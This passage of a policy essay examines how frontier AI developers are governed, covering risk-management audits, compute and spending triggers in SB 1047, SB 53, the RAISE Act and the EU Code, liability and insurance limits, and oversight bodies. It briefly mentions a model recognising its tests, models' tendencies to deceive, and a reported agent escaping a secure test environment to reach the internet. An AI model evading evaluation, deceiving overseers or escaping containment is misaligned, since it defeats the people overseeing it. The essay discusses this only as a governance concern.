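The last row is the most useful to advocates of ERM. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and calculated what a company would score if it adopted all of them. It would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. It would score only 28% on risk analysis, partly because no company states a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better risk analysis may need new methods, whereas good governance practices already exist but companies mostly haven't adopted them. If they're right, a developer could improve its governance now.

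Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from established risk management, so a low score means that a company hasn't committed to those practices in writing. The scores don't measure whether the practices would make a company safer. The team looked only at published frameworks, so Microsoft and Amazon, which have long-established corporate governance, may do more than their frameworks describe, while another company may do less than it promises. Anthropic's score is for its policy before a February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance.

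### Risk officers and auditors so far

In his 2023 paper, Schuett found no sign that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. Some of these gaps have since narrowed.

In SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies, Anthropic came closest to having a chief risk officer, scoring 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Nine companies scored zero on this criterion. Anthropic's officer approved training and deployment decisions and also oversaw how the company carried out its policy. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the role belonged to the first or second line of defense. The distinction matters because someone who approves a release is badly placed to review it independently.

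Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that in February 2026 Altman appointed Dylan Scandinaro, previously on Anthropic's technical staff, as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. Altman said that Scandinaro would lead the company's efforts to prepare for and mitigate severe risks, and would help make changes across the company. That remit is broad, but leading work to reduce risks is different from challenging the people who do it. The role has also been unsettled, as OpenAI reassigned the Preparedness team's first leader, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers left the team soon afterwards.

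Board committees have become somewhat more common. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, which earned it 90% for board-level risk oversight, the same score as Naver, a South Korean company. Anthropic scored 25% because its framework had no such committee, but it has one now. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the filing describes a board safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

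Internal audit is harder to find in the frameworks. At least seven of the twelve companies scored zero for it. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because its framework comes under the company's wider governance, which includes independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft's auditors assess AI risks and controls or only check that staff follow the procedures. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised internal and external audits of compliance with its framework. Auditors could confirm that either company had complied without checking whether its safeguards work.

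### Paperwork and control

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has warned about this kind of audit for two decades. In his lecture *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he distinguished the primary risk that an organisation exists to manage from the secondary risk of being blamed. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is losing money or reputation over them. Power argued that organisations were putting more and more effort into managing secondary risk.

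Power didn't think the people involved were foolish, since it makes sense for someone who can lose her job over a bad outcome to keep a record showing that she followed the rules. But when everyone does this, people spend their time documenting and write things that nobody can hold against them. His example was the university reference, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to find out about candidates instead.

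Power returned to the subject after the financial crisis in *The risk management of nothing*. He argued that ERM had followed "the logic of the audit trail" and failed to confront how risks connect, and that at worst the security it offered was an illusion. In a paper covered by the trade publication Risk.net in *Enterprise risk management 'doesn't work'*, Power and David Martin, chief risk officer of the investment firm AllianceBernstein, argued that ERM at financial institutions could even add to risk. In New Zealand, Kevin Jenkins, who has led inquiries into management failures, wondered in *Chaos in the risk universe* (2025) whether risk management has any empirical basis or is "just paperwork".

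The same thing could happen at an AI developer. A tester notices that a model seems to recognise its tests and enters this in the risk register. A manager marks it "under review", the release goes ahead, and everyone can later prove that they did their part.

Advocates of ERM can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion. Power himself wanted organisations to keep managing risk, but in an "intelligent" way that lets people question the control system and admit mistakes without automatic blame. Schuett's auditors would have much the same job. In the tester's case, an auditor checking compliance would confirm that the register had an entry, while one checking effectiveness would ask what the manager did next and whether anyone found a better test. But Anthropic and G42 committed to compliance audits, so Power's criticism applies to much of what developers have promised, though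 not to what Schuett proposed.

Martin and Power were also criticizing something narrower than the three lines. They defined ERM as a purely quantitative approach and pictured a risk officer controlling every risk from a single dashboard. A developer can give its risk team the power to challenge researchers, and let its auditors report to the board, without reducing every risk to a number.

The objection also applies to product-level oversight. OpenAI's release process relies on a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and an anxious employee can write either one defensively. Power is less bleak in his later *Artefacts of risk management* than in his earlier work. He describes skilled people who sometimes resist the pressure to produce an audit trail and sometimes give in to it. How a company sets up its oversight, and whom it hires, may therefore matter more than whether that oversight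 is enterprise-wide or product-level.

The evidence is the weakest part of the reply. Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines reduce risk, even though 75% of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey across 166 countries said that their organisations used the model. One difficulty is that companies implement it so differently that researchers can't easily compare them, a point Schuett credits to the language model GPT-3. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the sample was small. Banks have used the three lines more widely than most companies, so their failures are a harder test of the model.

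## The case for making the developer, not the model, the subject of law

A developer that voluntarily sets up three lines of defense can later abolish them. A law could require it to keep them, but lawmakers would first have to decide whom the law applies to. The best-known early American bill applied to a developer only if it had trained a particular kind of model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law should instead apply to large developers as companies. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Ball, a policy analyst, wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office and now works at OpenAI.

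A law needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings a company under it, and duties for the companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base both on the company, although they take no position on how strict the duties should be. A law could instead base only one of them on the company. It could apply to any company that has trained a very large model and require that company to vet its employees, or it could apply to any company that spends enough on AI and require only a test of each model.

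### Why training compute is a poor trigger

The usual trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. American laws mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach it. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for danger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

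SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used this line. Its final version covered a model if the training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Also in September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which it had trained to reason through a problem before answering. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and skill at coding also helps with cyberattacks. Yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Their evidence is indirect. A Microsoft paper put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that Microsoft may have published by accident.

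These models also showed that a developer can improve a model's performance on many tasks after training by giving it longer to think. This uses more compute for each answer, which a threshold based on training compute does not include. Google, DeepSeek and others soon adopted the method.

Even training compute is hard to count. If a developer has a large model write practice problems for a smaller one, lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to write them counts towards the smaller model's total. They would also need rules for training runs that crash and repeat some of their work, and for models that keep learning while customers use them. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor that stays below the compute threshold, they would have to decide whether the law covers that too.

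Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but they worry that states would answer them differently and that companies would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then spend their time auditing how companies count operations, which wouldn't make anybody safer.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Better methods produce dangerous abilities with less compute, so the law misses them, while cheaper compute brings ordinary models over the threshold. Maldonado (2026), in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

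Ball and Ramakrishnan object to the alternative of using dangerous abilities themselves as the legal trigger. They argue that researchers still disagree about how to measure some of these abilities, such as a tendency to deceive, and that they may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because the law would apply to a company only once it had found one in its model.

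### Counting dollars instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a different trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would also consider counting only compute spending.

Proponents expect a legal trigger based on the developer to cover the right companies because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten American firms build them. The list of these firms changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and a legislator without technical training can follow it. The law would exclude small companies but would have covered OpenAI when it introduced o1-mini, regardless of the model's size.

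A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, use tests of common control to treat related companies as one. With so few firms at the frontier, attempted evasion would also be easy to spot.

Spending is still only a stand-in for danger. If a small company can copy a frontier model for far less than $1 billion, it could have a dangerous product. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large developers would not be enough in that case, and say they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They would still regulate the leading companies, because they expect those companies to encounter new dangers first.

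### Duties that reach beyond the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe several dangers that legal requirements for models would miss, because the dangers don't come from a property of the developer's own model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains its own model. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such things.

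Their most useful example is a company with two models. The company has kept dangerous biological data out of one, a highly capable agent, while the other is much weaker but has some of that data. Each might pass its own review, yet the two could be dangerous if they worked together. A reviewer would have to look at both models and at who inside the company can connect them.

Rules about models also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and attach them to other software. A definition that covered every small change would require endless reports, while a looser one could miss a change that mattered. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying, and between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase the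 risk substantially. Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow a similar schedule.

The case for regulating developers leaves open how strict the law should be. A light law would only require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest version Ball and Ramakrishnan describe resembles nuclear regulation, with operating licenses and continuous inspections. Most of these laws would still involve testing models, but as part of the developer's wider duties.

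### Banks, insurers and drug makers

Ball and Ramakrishnan take their main precedent from finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers largely as companies, often with requirements that depend on their size, whereas drug law starts with the individual drug. They attribute this difference to what can happen after a product is sold. A drug normally doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

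An AI model that customers reach over the internet is closer to the bank's product. The developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time, and attackers keep finding new ways around them. If the developer publishes the weights, however, it can't take them back, and the model is then more like a drug.

The financial parallel has other limits. Bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, but no one has a comparable number for an AI developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that finance also has rules for particular products, such as consumer protection laws. Their precedent therefore supports adding duties on the company more than giving up rules for its products.

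### Replies from the other camps

People defend compute thresholds mostly because they are practical. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that developers can measure compute and outsiders can verify it. A company can also estimate it before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. They admit that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

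Spending isn't obviously easier to count. Google designs its own chips and builds AI into its search engine, so it would have to decide how much of that work counts as frontier research. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, warned that companies would find creative ways to account for compute. They compared this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. Companies could use similar tricks to stay below a $1 billion threshold. Still, a company that spends tens of billions would exceed the threshold however it did its accounting, so the disputes would mostly involve companies whose spending is close to $1 billion.

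The o1-mini example is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows a flaw in the final version of SB 1047 that a better-drafted model trigger could have avoided. In May 2024, the bill had an alternative test for models trained with enough compute to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That test might have covered o1-mini, but legislators replaced it with the $100 million cost floor after critics said the bill would stifle innovation.

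Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the capabilities that create catastrophic risk, with regular updates to the definition. OpenAI has likewise called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Such a definition would track danger more closely than one based on spending, but it would give developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring every developer above a low compute threshold to run the tests, and reserving heavier duties for models whose results show dangerous capabilities.

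Another camp would regulate what people do with AI. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether anyone would use the system in a high-risk setting. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a customer can't detect or repair a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. They also think rules on use can burden far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions affecting jobs and services. Read literally, it might have required an assessment from an employer that used a chatbot to draft a job advertisement.

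A badly drafted bill doesn't discredit every rule on use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some are justified. Maldonado would leave discrimination and surveillance to laws on use and limit frontier laws to catastrophic risk. That division seems sensible, because an employer can check its hiring decisions for bias but can't inspect a developer's training run.

### What the laws require

California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all combine rules about models with rules about companies. SB 1047 never took effect. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

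| Measure | Trigger | Unit assessed | Internal deployment | Boards and named officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A model that takes more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Each covered model | Developer assesses the model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation | Senior staff answer for the safety plan; the chief technology officer or someone more senior signs a yearly compliance statement |
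| SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | The developer's management of its frontier models, plus each new model | Safety framework covers internal use; the state receives regular summaries of risk assessments | Framework describes internal governance; officers and directors receive employees' safety reports quarterly |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but the regulator must agree to any change in the schedule | Framework describes internal governance; company names three contacts |
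| EU Code | A model with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Each such model, under one framework for the company | Risk plans and reports cover internal use | Company assigns oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk, from the board down |

Whether a law applies because of a model or a company's size is a poor guide to the duties it imposes. SB 1047's coverage depended on a model, yet the bill would have made senior people personally answerable for the safety plan. SB 53 looks at the size of the company but lets it choose and describe its own governance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as a name for the general approach, in which developers design their own risk management and the state checks what they claim. The paper treats which companies the law should cover as one of the main choices California still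 has to make.

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the act's duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. A startup that had raised billions but had no revenue would come under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger but escape SB 53's heavier duties.

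A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this framework "enterprise-wide" in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. It must address the company's governance, security and internal use of models, but only for the company's frontier models. A model like o1-mini could therefore fall outside it, even at a company that the law covers.

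Legislators deliberately excluded models below the compute threshold. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists this exclusion among several changes made to answer opponents. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. New York made a similar change. According to Maldonado, its act originally covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

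SB 53 settles one of the counting questions by including the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's total. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass another law to change the threshold.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to plan for and report on risks from their internal use of models, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. This is the clearest way the laws go beyond a release test. California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state keeps the summaries confidential.

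Three months is a long time between summaries. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and six weeks of use could begin and end between two summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model inside the company.

The New York State Senate's text of the rewritten RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but adds a duty that resembles financial regulation. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about itself. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, and every developer must name three people to answer the regulator's questions. Developers must renew the statement at least every two years and share the regulator's costs. The statements go to a new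 office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers.

The contacts only have to answer inquiries, so naming them does not make anyone responsible for the risk. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million, and even $3 million is only 0.6% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

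The EU Code is the most specific about who does what. It divides the work into overseeing risk, managing risk, supporting and monitoring how risk is managed, and providing assurance that this is adequate. A company can meet this commitment by giving oversight to a board committee and making the heads of research or product responsible for managing the risks. A chief risk officer who doesn't also run the core business can do the monitoring, and the head of internal audit can provide the assurance. This is close to the three lines that Schuett proposed, with the board above them.

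A model still triggers these duties, however. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can change the number. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a possible intermediate step. The Code suggests that a hybrid can achieve much, because lawmakers don't need a spending trigger to require a board committee and a chief risk officer.

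SB 53 also involves the board, though more narrowly. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. Directors would then find it harder to claim they weren't told, which could matter if shareholders sued.

### The next laws, and Washington

Newer state rules add duties for the company. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois has passed a law with the same thresholds, and its annual independent audits begin in 2028. In November 2026, Newsom released proposals from an expert panel that go further. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and that the state could limit the practice. The compute figure covers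 a company's research as a whole, so a review of one finished model would not produce it. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, stresses that none of the proposals is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes both moves and EPIC's view that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

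Congress does have that power. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On November 19, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The rewrite would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan's party will control both houses of Congress from January, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame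 and colleagues, 2026).

Until Congress acts, developers have to follow each state's rules. From January 2027, a company that discovers a critical safety incident will normally have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York.

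## The case that companies cannot oversee catastrophic risk alone

Most of these laws let a developer write its own safety framework and decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, thinks companies can't be left to make that decision for long, however well they organise their committees. He based this view, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), on OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman the month before. If he is right, whether an outsider can overrule a company matters more than whether the company assesses risk for each model or across all its activities.

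### Tallarita's argument

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, had no formal say. But when the board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft prepared to hire him and key members of his team. Matteo Gatti's review of Tallarita's article on the legal site Jotwell explains why Tallarita thought this amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's charter binds only that company, and its staff can take what they know to an employer with no such charter.

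Investors can also go elsewhere. Tallarita expected that if a developer's founders wrote a perfect rule putting safety ahead of profit, the company would raise less money than a rival with a vaguer rule, and so have less to spend on chips and researchers. He called the way profit wins out in companies with a social purpose "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, he thought a watertight defence might be possible but that nobody had yet designed one.

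The last step in Tallarita's argument concerns control. No contract can cover every event, so corporate governance gives someone, usually the board, the right to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. A board can use that right to close a dangerous factory, but Tallarita asked what it would be worth if the company couldn't turn off an uncontrollable AI system. He concluded that governments would need "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation, and that good corporate governance could help only "in the transitional phase".

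This last step is weaker than it looks, because a government couldn't turn off an uncontrollable system either. The danger is a reason to act early, but an alert board could do that too. The points about staff and investors are better arguments for outside authority. A national law still applies to an engineer's work when she moves to a rival in the same country, and an investor can't avoid it by backing that rival. The law may not cover developers abroad, and Gatti says a multilateral approach would ideally work best.

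Tallarita still wanted companies to keep experimenting. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, so its success depends largely on how much of the damage from a catastrophe a company's owners would pay for.

### A hypothetical company worth $1.5 trillion

Shareholders have limited liability. If the company causes more harm than it can pay for, they lose their shares, but the victims normally can't claim the shareholders' other property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, notes that some legal doctrines make owners liable beyond that limit. It also gives the usual defence of limited liability, that it subsidises entrepreneurship. For a company with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, the subsidy can be very large.

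Suppose an AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. That valuation is the low end of the range that media reports gave for Anthropic's possible value in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

- The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year.
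- The shareholders can lose only the $1.5 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1.5 billion a year.
- Removing the risk completely would justify spending up to $10 billion a year, but the shareholders' own interest supports at most $1.5 billion, or 15% of that.

If the developer could halve the risk for $2 billion a year, the public would avoid $5 billion of expected harm, but the shareholders would avoid only $750 million of expected losses, so they would do better to refuse. If the possible harm were $100 trillion instead, the shareholders' expected loss would still be $1.5 billion, and they would have a financial reason to fund only 1.5% of the justified precaution.

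Even the 15% figure depends on the courts making the company pay everything it had. But the calculation includes only what shareholders would lose on this one company. A pension fund invested across the whole economy would also lose money on its other holdings, and executives would be exposed to the catastrophe themselves. At Anthropic, the founders and a trust will also hold most of the control after the share sale, so decisions won't depend only on the interests of ordinary shareholders.

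Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't fully compensate its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental harm, including one on drilling companies, as strong evidence that such companies take less care. In theory, being judgment-proof can also encourage precaution, because if the company goes bankrupt, its owners would have lost the money they spent on safety to victims anyway. But the hypothetical developer has only a 0.1% chance of that bankruptcy, so this effect lowers the owners' cost for each dollar of precaution by only a tenth of a cent.

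Trout doubts that this is the main problem with AI developers. He thinks neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The largest technology companies could easily pay that sum. Trout thought in 2025 that it might bankrupt Anthropic, but by June 2026 Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash. No AI developer could pay $10 trillion, however, and Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company.

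### Losing ground to a careless rival

Trout thinks competition distorts developers' decisions at least as much as limited liability does. Competition can make products safer when customers notice their faults. For example, a developer whose models stop inventing facts will sell more. But customers can't see that a model has become less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. The developer has to spend money and months on that improvement now, and a rival that skips it may take the market.

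As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey is only indirect evidence, since researchers in most fields might say something similar about work they value.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, interprets the prospectus for the company's share sale to mean that Anthropic will give outside evaluators access to its work whatever its rivals do, but won't carry out the rest of Amodei's plan alone. On thezvi's reading, the prospectus also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build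 better ones. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes an earlier draft of the prospectus, which described a continuous series of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

Developers do sometimes stop on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet, and it abandoned the model involved. This was a real sacrifice, and it counts against the claim that no leading company would slow down while others continued. But OpenAI was responding to an event that had already happened, and a company running a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe will usually have no such event to respond to.

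### The limits of insurance

Insurance could in principle close the gap in the hypothetical example. An insurer that covered the full $10 trillion would have to charge at least $10 billion a year. If it could see that the developer had halved the risk, it could cut the premium by $5 billion, and the $2 billion precaution would then pay for itself. The law would have to make the developer buy the policy, because its shareholders gain nothing from insuring losses they would never have to pay.

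No insurer could sell that much cover. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover, or 0.2% of the harm in the example. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to meet unexpected losses of every kind.

Anthropic's prospectus makes the same point about its own business, warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover for a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. It also warns that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms "or at all", which could leave it with large uninsured losses, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies include such warnings partly to protect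 themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the figures and with what insurers were already doing. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

Some insurers are more hopeful about smaller losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes insurers, academics and staff of AI developers, argues that policies paying out billions of dollars for accidents with AI agents are achievable by 2030. For society-wide harm, it proposes other arrangements, such as a mutual (an insurer owned by the AI developers it covers), catastrophe bonds and government backstops. A mutual is somewhat attractive as a form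 of oversight because each member would pay for the others' carelessness and so want to inspect them. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the market growing.

Much of this is modelled on nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and share larger losses, and the law caps their total liability. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a similar federal backstop for AI, with licensed organisations to verify developers' safety. A cap brings back the problem in the hypothetical example, since the public again bears all losses above it. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends compulsory insurance on the nuclear model but accepts that insurance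 can't replace regulation.

### A board that can overrule the company

If financial incentives can't make a company careful enough, an outside body could have the power to refuse permission. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos propose such a body, based on Meta's Oversight Board, of which both are members. Meta set up the Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has agreed to comply with the Board's decisions on whether a post stays up or comes down, but the Board can only make recommendations on wider policy.

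In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that AI developers should create oversight bodies with funding that the company can't take back and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. Each body would judge the company against standards that the company couldn't rewrite when they became inconvenient, and would publish its reasons. The company would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest. Yoshino and Lemos consider Anthropic's trust original but too secretive to do this job.

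By its own count, the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. "In part" could cover widely varying degrees of compliance. Still, a large company has accepted binding decisions by outsiders for years, which no AI developer has done for its releases.

The stakes were much lower for Meta's Oversight Board, however. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, and Meta can usually reverse a mistaken restoration. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions, and wrongly approving one might cause irreversible harm. Meta also kept final authority over the decisions most like training or releasing a model. A body that binds only one developer does not constrain its rivals, so the staff and investors Tallarita worried about could still leave for them.

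### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An industry-wide body would deal with that last problem if enough developers joined. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body with US government backing in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

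By then the government's role had shrunk. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia objected, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from Li Jia's (2026) *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three companies now plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight. In September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but as of early December there was no public sign that it had launched.

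SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. As of September, the organisers hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think has too few resources. They hadn't settled the membership rules either.

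The comparison with FINRA makes SAFA look stronger than it would be. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. SAFA would start with voluntary membership and no supervisor. Li reports that the organisers don't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. A careful member could therefore still lose ground to a company outside SAFA.

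Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA could shut out smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal center, complained that the big developers were writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more government oversight. Common rules for incident reports and auditors would still be useful, and a later law could make them compulsory. Without such a law, SAFA would be closer to companies jointly overseeing themselves than to the public authority Tallarita had in mind.

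### Outsiders and the company's own records

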